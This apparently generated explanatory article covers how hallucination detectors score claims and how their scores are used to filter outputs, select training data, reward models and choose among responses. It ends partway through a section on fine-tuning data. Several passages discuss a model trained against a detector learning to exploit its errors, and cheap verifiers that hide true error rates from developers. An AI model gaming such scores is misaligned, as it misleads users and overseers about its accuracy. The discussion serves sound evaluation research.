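# Using hallucination detectors to filter outputs, train language models and choose between them

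## What a hallucination detector measures and how its score can be used

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent text whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or that the text it was given does not support. A hallucination detector is any procedure that scores how likely a response, a single claim or a span of words is to be hallucinated. Researchers first built detectors to measure how reliable models were. Developers now also use the scores to block doubtful responses, choose training examples, reward truthful answers during training, and decide which model to build on.

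### Extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with text that the model received. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of a source text in which the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary that gives the year as 2021. An extrinsic hallucination arises when the model has no such text and draws on what it learned in training. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and a model that praises its collection of novels.

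Definitions of extrinsic hallucination differ. In the 2022 survey, it is any statement that the source text neither supports nor contradicts, even a true one. Bang and colleagues use the term for statements that conflict with the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose data ends in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also includes statements that conflict with external reality. Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, so working detectors check statements against Wikipedia or the web, and extrinsic hallucination as they measure it is effectively a false statement.

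A statement can be true and still contradict its source. If a document says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars and the user asks what the document says, the answer "Paris" is true but is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

### Checking claims against retrieved documents

The most thorough detectors take a response apart and look up each piece. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern with a metric for biographies. A language model breaks the response into claims that each carry one piece of information. A search system retrieves passages from Wikipedia. A second model, the verifier, then reads each claim next to its passages and returns a verdict. The result is the factual precision of the response:

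$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that the knowledge source supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

The formula gives every claim the same weight and assumes that the knowledge source does not contradict itself. The average excludes responses in which the model declines to answer.

One sentence from their data shows the steps. Asked for a biography of Ylona Garcia, a model wrote that she had appeared on television and named three programmes. Suppose this sentence were the whole biography. Extraction yields eight claims. For each, the automated version of the metric retrieves five passages from Garcia's Wikipedia page and passes them to the verifier. The verdicts below, however, come from human fact-checkers who did the same job by hand.

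| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several TV shows | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
| The letters mean "All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party" | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
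| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

The two irrelevant claims matter only if Garcia appeared in those programmes, which Wikipedia does not confirm. They still count in the denominator, so factual precision is 4/8, or 0.5.

Precision alone favours saying little. A model that wrote only "Garcia has been on TV" would score 1.0. SAFE, a 2024 successor that searches Google instead of Wikipedia, therefore came with a second measure, F1@K, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adopted. It combines precision $P$ with a recall term $R=\min(S/K,1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims (the detail level) and $K$ is the number expected of a full answer, in practice the median across many models' responses:

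$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score is zero if the response has no supported claim. With $K$ set at 10 for illustration, the Garcia sentence has a recall of 0.4 and an F1@K of 0.44. Deleting the four unsupported claims raises F1@K to 0.57. Deleting everything except one supported claim lowers it to 0.18.

VeriScore, Song and colleagues' metric, extracts only verifiable claims, whereas FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including opinions and jokes that no search could confirm. It reads each sentence with its neighbours so that it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. Three annotators compared its claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 extracting and verifying the claims.

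VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55% of them, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for about 42%, often because no result mentioned some part of the claim. A low score can therefore mean that a response is false or that its subject is obscure.

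The other drawback is the time and computation required. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted about 60 model calls and searches for a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims, which took roughly 100 seconds. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and check all the claims in one pass, using search results for each sentence. It ran 6.6 times faster, and its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for whole models, so it is safer to use for ranking models than for judging a single response.

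### Detectors that do without a search

When the relevant text is available, as in summarisation or question answering over supplied documents, a classifier can compare the output with it directly. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that takes a document and a claim and returns a label with a short explanation. The label is "faithful" if an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the document, the claim is true. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) built RL4HS, a detector that reads the source and the whole response, reasons in writing, and lists the exact stretches of text that the source does not support. In one case, it picked out "catering services" from an article about a restaurant whose business record did not mention them.

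A different approach needs no document at all, only repeated answers from the model. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same, which they test by asking whether each answer implies the other. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

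$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their semantic entropy is zero. If eight share one meaning and two share another, it is 0.50, using natural logarithms. Ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, divides by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The method catches errors that vary from answer to answer, as when one model gave a different function for the protein STARD10 each time it was asked. It cannot catch an error that the model repeats consistently, such as a common misconception in its training data. It can also group answers incorrectly. When some answers gave the year of a product launch and others gave the full date, it treated the model as uncertain.

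For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the passage into claims, generate questions that each claim could answer, and measure the entropy of new answers to those questions.

Probes use the model's internal activations instead of repeated sampling. While a model processes text, each token (a word or piece of a word) has a list of internal numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier on those numbers. The simplest probe computes $p_i=\sigma(w\cdot h_i+b)$, where $h_i$ holds the activations for token $i$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled the training data. A trained probe takes almost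 no compute to run, but it requires access to the model's internals and is better suited to detecting invented entities than false relations between real ones.

The last kind of detector is a language model that judges an answer using only the question and the answer itself. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a judge to write its own criteria for each case, weight them, score the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and take the weighted sum. They repeat this several times and average the results. When the answer gave "Norway" as the host country of the 1948 Winter Olympics, the judge correctly placed the games in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and returned a score of 1. The judge can't look facts up, so a check like this depends on what the model has already learned.

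### How often detectors are right

Most detectors give each statement a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a statement is flagged. The true positive rate is the share of hallucinations that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of sound statements that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen sound statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

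AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often claims are hallucinated, so that 80% of the claims it scores at 0.8 are hallucinations. To choose the best of several responses, a detector only needs to rank them well, but a fixed cut-off that should mean the same thing on every topic also requires calibration.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on answers about a sentence long, across 30 combinations of model and task. Its AUROC averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the wording. On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.71 for an adapted version of semantic entropy and 0.90 for their best probe, which also used small trainable additions to the model's layers. At a false positive rate of 10%, that probe detected about 70% of the invented entities.

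The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common hallucinations are. If 300 of 1,000 claims are hallucinations, a detector that flags 70% of hallucinations and 10% of correct claims raises 210 correct alarms and 70 false ones. If a better model hallucinates in only 100 of 1,000 claims, the same detector raises 70 correct alarms and 90 false ones. The labels used to measure such rates are also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

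Researchers usually report a classifier's F1, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of flagged items that are real hallucinations) and recall (the true positive rate). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the hallucinated and faithful classes. FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 out of 100 over twelve test sets, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 82.1 for o3, two OpenAI models from 2025. The 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is too small to matter, but FaithLens is much cheaper. Si and colleagues paid about $0.10 to check 1,200 examples with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

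Finding the exact hallucinated words is much harder than labelling a claim. The larger RL4HS model, with 14 billion parameters, reached an average span F1 of 58.3, a measure of how well the characters it flagged overlap with those marked by human annotators. OpenAI's o3 scored 51.2 and GPT-5 scored 42.2. GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text than RL4HS did (71% against 56%), but about 70% of what it flagged was not hallucinated. Su and colleagues trained and tested RL4HS on the same collection, RAGTruth, which gives it an advantage over general models. A model of the same size trained only to imitate the human labels scored 55.4, so reinforcement learning accounts for about three points.

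Small detectors can also gain sensitivity by raising more false alarms. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, which marks errors in mathematical reasoning token by token. On flawed solutions to one set of problems, its smallest version (0.6 billion parameters) had an F1 of 63.6, compared with 55.1 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about fifty times larger. On correct solutions, it flagged about 5% of the tokens, while QwQ-32B flagged 0.2%.

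A detector can estimate a model's average factual precision accurately even when it misjudges many individual claims. In the original FActScore experiments, a verifier built on a small Llama model estimated the factual precision of ChatGPT's biographies to within 0.4 percentage points because its errors in the two directions nearly cancelled. Its F1 for finding individual unsupported claims was 70.5. Using ChatGPT as the verifier raised F1 to 80.2, but the estimated average was off by 6.8 points, mostly because ChatGPT accepted claims it should have rejected. Without retrieved passages, ChatGPT's F1 fell to 25.4. These models are from 2023, but the distinction still holds. An accurate average is needed to compare two models, but rewarding one response over another requires correct verdicts on individual claims.

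### Training methods that can use the score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, it adjusts the model $\pi$ to reduce $-\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which makes that response more probable. Developers can use a detector beforehand to choose which responses to include in the training set. SFT uses no examples of bad responses, so the model gets no direct signal about what to avoid.

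Direct preference optimization (DPO) supplies that signal through pairs. Each pair has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ to the same prompt, and a detector can decide which is which. Training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, each measured against the frozen copy. In the standard form, the pairs stay fixed while the model changes.

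Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model being trained, the policy, writes new responses and learns from their scores. For each prompt the policy samples a group of responses, and every response gets a reward $R_i$. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose four biographies have factual precisions of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The update makes the last biography more probable and the others less probable, with a cap on how far a single step can go. Then the policy writes new responses and the cycle repeats. If all four biographies had the same score, the group would provide no training signal.

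The KL penalty restrains this process. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Training then maximises the reward-based objective minus $\beta$ times this quantity. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its old behaviour to increase its reward. The penalty applies equally to changes that make the model more truthful and changes that only improve its detector score.

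### How far each use lets a model adapt to the detector

Choosing a base model by its hallucination rate creates the least opportunity to exploit the detector's errors, because the developer only scores a handful of finished models and doesn't use the scores to change their weights. The main danger is that the detector favours one model's style, or that a candidate's makers had already trained it against a similar test.

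Blocking or choosing outputs also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the model learns nothing about the detector. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N responses and keeps the one with the best score. That response may be the most truthful one, but it may still be one whose errors the detector missed. A larger N gives more chances of sampling either kind of response.

When a detector is used to choose training examples, the model starts to learn the detector's mistakes. If the detector systematically passes vague answers or rejects true statements about obscure people, SFT and DPO train the model to have the same preference. However, the data stay fixed during training, so the model's new wording isn't scored. This limits how far the model can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, but developers lose part of that protection if they generate and score new data after each round.

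Using a detector's score as a reward gives the model the most room to exploit the detector. In GRPO the detector scores new responses at every step, and anything that raises the score becomes more frequent in the next batch, where the policy can refine it further. RL4HS, which trains a detector, ran into a similar problem with its own reward. The model could easily earn the reward for listing no hallucinations in a clean text, while marking the right words in a faulty text was hard, so under plain GRPO it drifted towards flagging nothing. Su and colleagues halved the advantages for clean texts, and average recall rose from 47.3% to 51.2%. Lowering the reward for clean texts would not have helped, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change.

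Training a model against a detector's score invites Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes a target. The detector's speed also matters as much as its accuracy in training. At 100 seconds per response, scoring eight responses to each of 128 prompts would take 28 hours if the checks ran one after another. Probes are fast enough to avoid that delay, but they carry another risk. Each update that changes the model's answers can also change the activations the probe relies on, unless developers read those activations from a frozen copy of the model.

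## Blocking, trimming and choosing among outputs

The simplest way to use a detector is to act on the model's outputs without changing the model. A system can withhold a response that scores badly, delete or hedge the doubtful claims, have the model try again, send doubtful cases to a more expensive verifier, or sample several responses and release the one with the best score. Any of these can lower the share of false statements that readers see. They also remove true statements, and every extra check takes time and money.

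### What to do with a flagged claim

Many systems act on single claims, because withholding a whole response over one wrong claim in twenty also discards the correct ones. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three ways of acting on single claims. They used 916 answers that a detector had flagged in RAGTruth, the human-annotated collection used for RL4HS. A verifier checked the 7,926 claims in those answers against the source text and judged 3,014 unsupported.

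The first version of the system deleted those claims. The second replaced a claim with the closest passage from the source if the result passed another check. The third tried to rewrite the claim first, and replaced or deleted it if that failed. For example, one answer stated that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the possible 15-year sentence. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained a hallucination.

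| | Before repair | Deletion | Replacement | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers with a hallucination, Qwen judge | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Same, Llama judge | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Same, Gemma judge | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, and deletion was the safest but removed the most content. The judges' absolute scores are less trustworthy. Every judge was too strict, flagging more than the 81% of unrepaired answers in which human annotators had found hallucinations. The largest improvement also came from the judge in the same model family as the verifier. The remaining text is not always useful either. In one case the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its overwhelming menu, and this counted as content kept.

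Regeneration lets the model correct its own output. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop in which a detector marks the unsupported statements in a medical summary, the model revises them, and the detector checks the new version. The loop stops when the detector finds no more unsupported statements or after a fixed number of rounds.

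A filter that deletes unsupported claims is most likely to wrongly remove true facts that are rarely written down, because when a search finds nothing, they look the same as invented ones. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) therefore keeps "unknown" as a separate label. An unknown claim never counts as supported, but it triggers further retrieval, a clarifying question, abstention or a stronger check. A system could also keep the claim and tell the reader that it found no confirmation.

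### How many flags are correct

When hallucinations are rarer, false alarms make up more of a detector's flags, so a system that deletes every flagged claim loses more correct claims for each hallucination it removes. For example, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% might check two batches of 1,000 claims.

| | 100 claims are false | 10 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
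| False claims flagged | 90 | 9 |
| True claims flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 8.3% |
| Claims that pass | 820 | 892 |
| False claims among those that pass | 10 | 1 |
| Error rate after deleting flagged claims | 1.2% | 0.11% |

Deletion cuts the error rate to roughly an eighth or a ninth of its old level in both batches. In the first, readers lose one true claim for each false one removed. In the second, they lose eleven. If $p$ is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are correct is

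$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half the flags to be correct when 1% of claims are false, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%. A detector that was worth using on an older model can therefore do more harm than good on a newer one that makes fewer mistakes.

Real verifiers are often worse than this example. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of their claims to the human annotations, and 17% of those were unsupported. Their verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims but also flagged 27% of the supported ones, so only 40% of its flags were correct. Its AUROC was 0.88, so a detector that ranks claims well can still be a poor basis for deleting them at a given threshold. The system also edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean.

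Checking flags with a second model helps somewhat. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a human audit of flagged claims found 284 real hallucinations and 235 verifier errors. A second model agreed with the verifier on 234 of the hallucinations and 113 of the errors. Acting only on flags where both models agree would raise the share of correct flags in the audited set from 55% to 67%, but would miss 50 real hallucinations. The second model made 906 judgements for $6.34, so the missed hallucinations are likely to matter more than the price.

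### Setting a threshold with a risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold releases fewer responses and makes fewer mistakes. The risk-coverage curve shows the whole exchange. For each threshold $t$,

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{\text{responses released}}{\text{all responses}},\qquad \text{risk}(t)=\frac{\text{wrong responses released}}{\text{responses released}}$$

The same definitions apply to claims. In the first batch above, releasing every claim gives 100% coverage and 10% risk, while using the filter gives 82% coverage and 1.2% risk. A detector that scored claims at random would leave the risk at 10% however many it removed. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, and lower values are better. It is $\text{AURC}=\int_0^1 r(c)\,dc$, where $r(c)$ is the risk at coverage $c$.

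Comparisons between methods are fair only at the same coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random also lowers the number of hallucinations per question asked. A product that answers half as many questions can halve that number without any ability to tell true answers from false ones.

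To set a threshold, a developer labels a sample of answers and sorts them from most to least trusted. Suppose the sample has 200 answers and the developer will accept a risk of 5%. The 100 most trusted answers contain 2 errors (a risk of 2%), the top 140 contain 7 (5%), and the top 160 contain 12 (7.5%). The developer sets the threshold at the score of the 140th answer, so the system will answer about 70% of questions. With only 7 errors, however, the true risk could plausibly be about 2% to 10%. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures this problem as the average gap between the risk a developer aimed for and the risk on new data.

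The acceptable risk depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a system $1-\tau$ points for a correct answer, subtracts $\tau$ for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. At $\tau=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a correct one gains, so answering scores better than abstaining only if more than 90% of the released answers are correct.

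The coverage possible at a given error limit depends heavily on the detector and the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the score was the average log-probability of the answer, the model could answer only 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate. Coverage at the same error rate rose to 46.3% when the model checked its own answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, self-checking did worse than adding up the log-probabilities.

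### Conformal factuality

Tuning a threshold on a labelled sample doesn't guarantee how it will perform on the next response. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique for choosing thresholds with a known failure rate. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used it to decide which claims to delete. Unlike a high hallucination score, a high score in their method means that a claim is probably true.

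Calibration starts with $n$ responses whose claims people have labelled. For each response $i$, let $V_i$ be the highest score that any false claim received. Deleting everything that scores $V_i$ or less would have removed all the errors from that response. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$, sorts the $V_i$ from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

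as the threshold for new responses. (The brackets mean rounding up.) The guarantee is

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is true})\ge 1-\alpha$$

With nine labelled responses and an $\alpha$ of 0.2, $k$ is 8. If the highest-scoring false claims in the nine responses scored 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the threshold is 0.8. The highest-scoring false claim in a tenth response from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten claims are ranked. In the lowest eight places, it scores no higher than the threshold, so the filter deletes it along with any other false claims in that response. This works even if the detector is inaccurate, but a bad detector raises the threshold until few claims remain.

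The argument works only if the labels are correct and the new prompts and responses are exchangeable with the calibration set, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. The guarantee is an average over prompts, so the filter can miss the target on one topic and delete more than necessary on another. An empty response counts as a success because it contains no false claims. With a target of 95%, a developer needs at least 19 labelled responses, because with fewer, $k$ exceeds $n$ and the filter has to delete everything.

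Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, and labelled the claims themselves. Of the practical ways to score a claim, the best was to sample five more responses and count how many repeated it. Filtering with this score raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%, but removed roughly half the claims. On questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share of responses without a false claim by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, it removed a tenth of the claims for a similar gain. One response listed four people called John Estes, and the filtered version kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes and his dates.

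In later tests with stricter targets, filtering removed much more of the output. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, filtered answers that Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini had written after several rounds of document search. At a target of 95%, between 96% and 97% of responses had no unsupported claim, up from 56% to 76% without filtering. But filtering kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left between half and nine-tenths of the responses empty.

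A newer model did not solve the problem. The same pair repeated the test in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which could decide when to search again. On Natural Questions, the collection of Google queries, the 95% target left 83% of responses empty, and only 89% of the others were fully supported. Counting the empty responses as successes brings the total to about 98%, which meets the target even though most users get no answer.

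Part of the problem was the setup. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 responses at a time, so at 95% the highest-scoring false claim among all 30 set the threshold. Their score measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages, and a sentence with the wrong date can resemble a passage almost as closely as one with the right date. The model that wrote the answers also labeled them, so the errors it failed to recognize affected both the calibration and the results.

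Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the exchangeability assumption. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and filtered responses from Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, most sharply in mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones had the same effect. Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the target rate but left many more responses empty. A developer who changes the model, or whose users start asking different questions, therefore has to label new data. They also found that DeBERTa, a small model that checks whether a text implies a claim, gave results comparable to scores from a large language model, using about a thirtieth of the computation per pass by their estimates.

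The same weakness appears when users push back. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), thresholds calibrated on ordinary prompts missed their 90% target for three of four models under social pressure. Recalibrating on prompts with the same pressure restored the rate to 90%. A good overall average can also hide differences between topics. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) found that using one threshold for all prompts, with an 80% target, was too strict for questions about inventions and too lenient for questions about landmarks. Adapting the threshold to the prompt reduced the difference.

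### Sending doubtful cases to a better verifier

A cascade runs a low-compute detector on every output and a higher-compute one only where the first result is inconclusive. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) shows the usual arrangement. The system first samples several answers from the model and measures how well they agree. It accepts the answer if they agree closely, flags it if they disagree widely, and otherwise samples answers from a second model and compares the two sets. If the first check uses $c_1$ units of compute, the second uses $c_2$, and a share $e$ of cases goes on to the second, the average compute per case is $c_1+e\,c_2$.

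In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) tested such a system with unusual care. Both work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells chatbots. Their cheap verifier was Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and the expensive one was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a short prompt and little reasoning. They ran both on 495 claims that people had labelled. They scored each verifier by balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, and then averaged the scores over 11 datasets.

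| | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims approved | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Cascade, about 30% sent on for low confidence | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Cascade, about 31% sent on at random | 73.4% | Not reported | $2.81 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |

The sample is too small to show that any of these accuracies differ. The cascade cost a third as much as Astra, but so did choosing the cases at random, so the saving came from using Astra less often. Jev's confidence was mediocre at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.72). Perfect routing would have reached 82.9% accuracy while sending only a fifth of the claims to Astra. Choosing the threshold on the same claims used to score the cascade would have made it look better, at 75.8% accuracy and $1.62, and published results often have this flaw.

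Accuracy also doesn't show how often a detector approves unsupported claims, which matters most to a reader. Jev approved almost a quarter of them, and Astra, at 187 times the cost, still approved one in seven. Jev could be much safer if it were used only for the claims on which its confidence was highest. Among the most confident 35%, it approved 2.1% of the unsupported claims, but a person or another system would have to check the other 65%.

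*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports that a fixed verifier misses a larger share of wrong answers as the model it checks improves. The tests used mathematics problems whose known answers were hidden from the verifier. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion, probably because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler. On a harder set, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. But it rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, and each rejection meant paying for a more expensive model.

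A developer who relies on the verifier to monitor the system won't notice the errors it misses. In an experiment where Rajput and colleagues kept retraining the cheap model on corrected answers, the verifier's estimate of the error rate in delivered answers stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Measuring the true rate requires a separate sample labelled by people or some other independent check.

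### Choosing the best of several responses

A system can write several responses and use the detector to choose one, instead of editing a single response. Researchers tried this on summaries before chatbots became common. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) used a 2019 test with 373 source sentences, each paired with one faithful and one unfaithful summary. The detector had to rank the faithful one higher. Models that were good at labelling were not always good at this task. *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020) tracked a general model during training to judge whether one sentence implies another. The model's accuracy at judging implication rose steadily, but its performance at ranking summaries fluctuated.

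Detector scores can still beat a simple vote. Min and colleagues used TokenHD to choose among ten solutions to each of a set of mathematics problems. The most common answer was right 25.8% of the time, and using the detector's scores raised accuracy to 31.8%. Perfect choices would have reached 56.4%, so the detector closed about a fifth of the gap between voting and choosing perfectly. Probes, covered in a later section, can do the same job with less computation.

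A detector can also guide a response while it is being written. *PrefixNLI* (2025) trained a small model to judge whether an incomplete summary is still faithful to its source, and used its scores to guide the choice of words. On two sets of news articles, faithfulness rose by 7.5 and 8 points for a generator with 1 billion parameters, but by only 2.9 and 5.5 points for one with 8 billion. The paper measured these gains with a second detector, MiniCheck, which is better than reusing the one that guided the word choice. GPT-4 also judged the guided summaries to be better at every generator size.

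Best-of-N favours responses that the detector overrates. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The highest of ten scores will on average be 2.2 standard deviations of quality above the mean, with 1.1 coming from true quality and 1.1 from detector error. With 100 responses, both parts grow to about 1.8. Quality still improves in this simple case, but it may not if the detector also makes systematic errors, such as scoring vague or confident wording too highly.

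Regenerating until something passes has a similar flaw, which is worst on difficult questions. Suppose a model answers an obscure question correctly 5% of the time, and the detector passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, with independent errors on each attempt. With one attempt, the system has a 4.5% chance of releasing a correct answer and a 9.5% chance of releasing a wrong one, and otherwise gives no answer. With up to ten attempts, the chance of a correct answer rises to 25%, but the chance of a wrong one rises to 53%. Retrying makes the system answer more often but not more reliably, since about two-thirds of released answers are wrong in both cases.

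Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming, where the verifier was a set of tests that some faulty programs could pass. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. When Stroebl and colleagues applied a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they ignored the cost of computation. When the penalty for a faulty program was larger than the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

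## Selecting and ranking training examples

Developers can apply a hallucination detector to a model's training examples so that the model makes fewer false statements. They can use the detector's scores to select responses for supervised fine-tuning or to rank pairs for DPO. The detector only has to run once on these examples, whereas an output filter has to run on every response for as long as the product is in use.

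### Whether a response is true and whether the model knows it

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model trained only to continue text so that it answers requests. Each example pairs an instruction with a target response written by a person or a stronger model. Developers can use a detector to find and drop target responses that contain false claims. But true responses can also cause hallucinations if they contain facts the model didn't learn in earlier training, because imitating them trains the model to give specific answers even when it lacks the information.

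Developers can therefore score an example in two ways. A truth score compares the target response with evidence, as fact-checking detectors do. A familiarity score compares the response with the answers that the model gives before training. The two scores can differ. When researchers asked Google's PaLM 2-S where Benedict is, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The reference answer is Hubbard County. A fact-checker would keep this example, but a familiarity filter would drop it. The reverse would happen if a target response repeated a misconception that also appeared in the model's answers.

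The Benedict question comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled test of whether training on unfamiliar facts does harm. The researchers turned a database of facts into short questions and put each one to the model with ten different prompts. For each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

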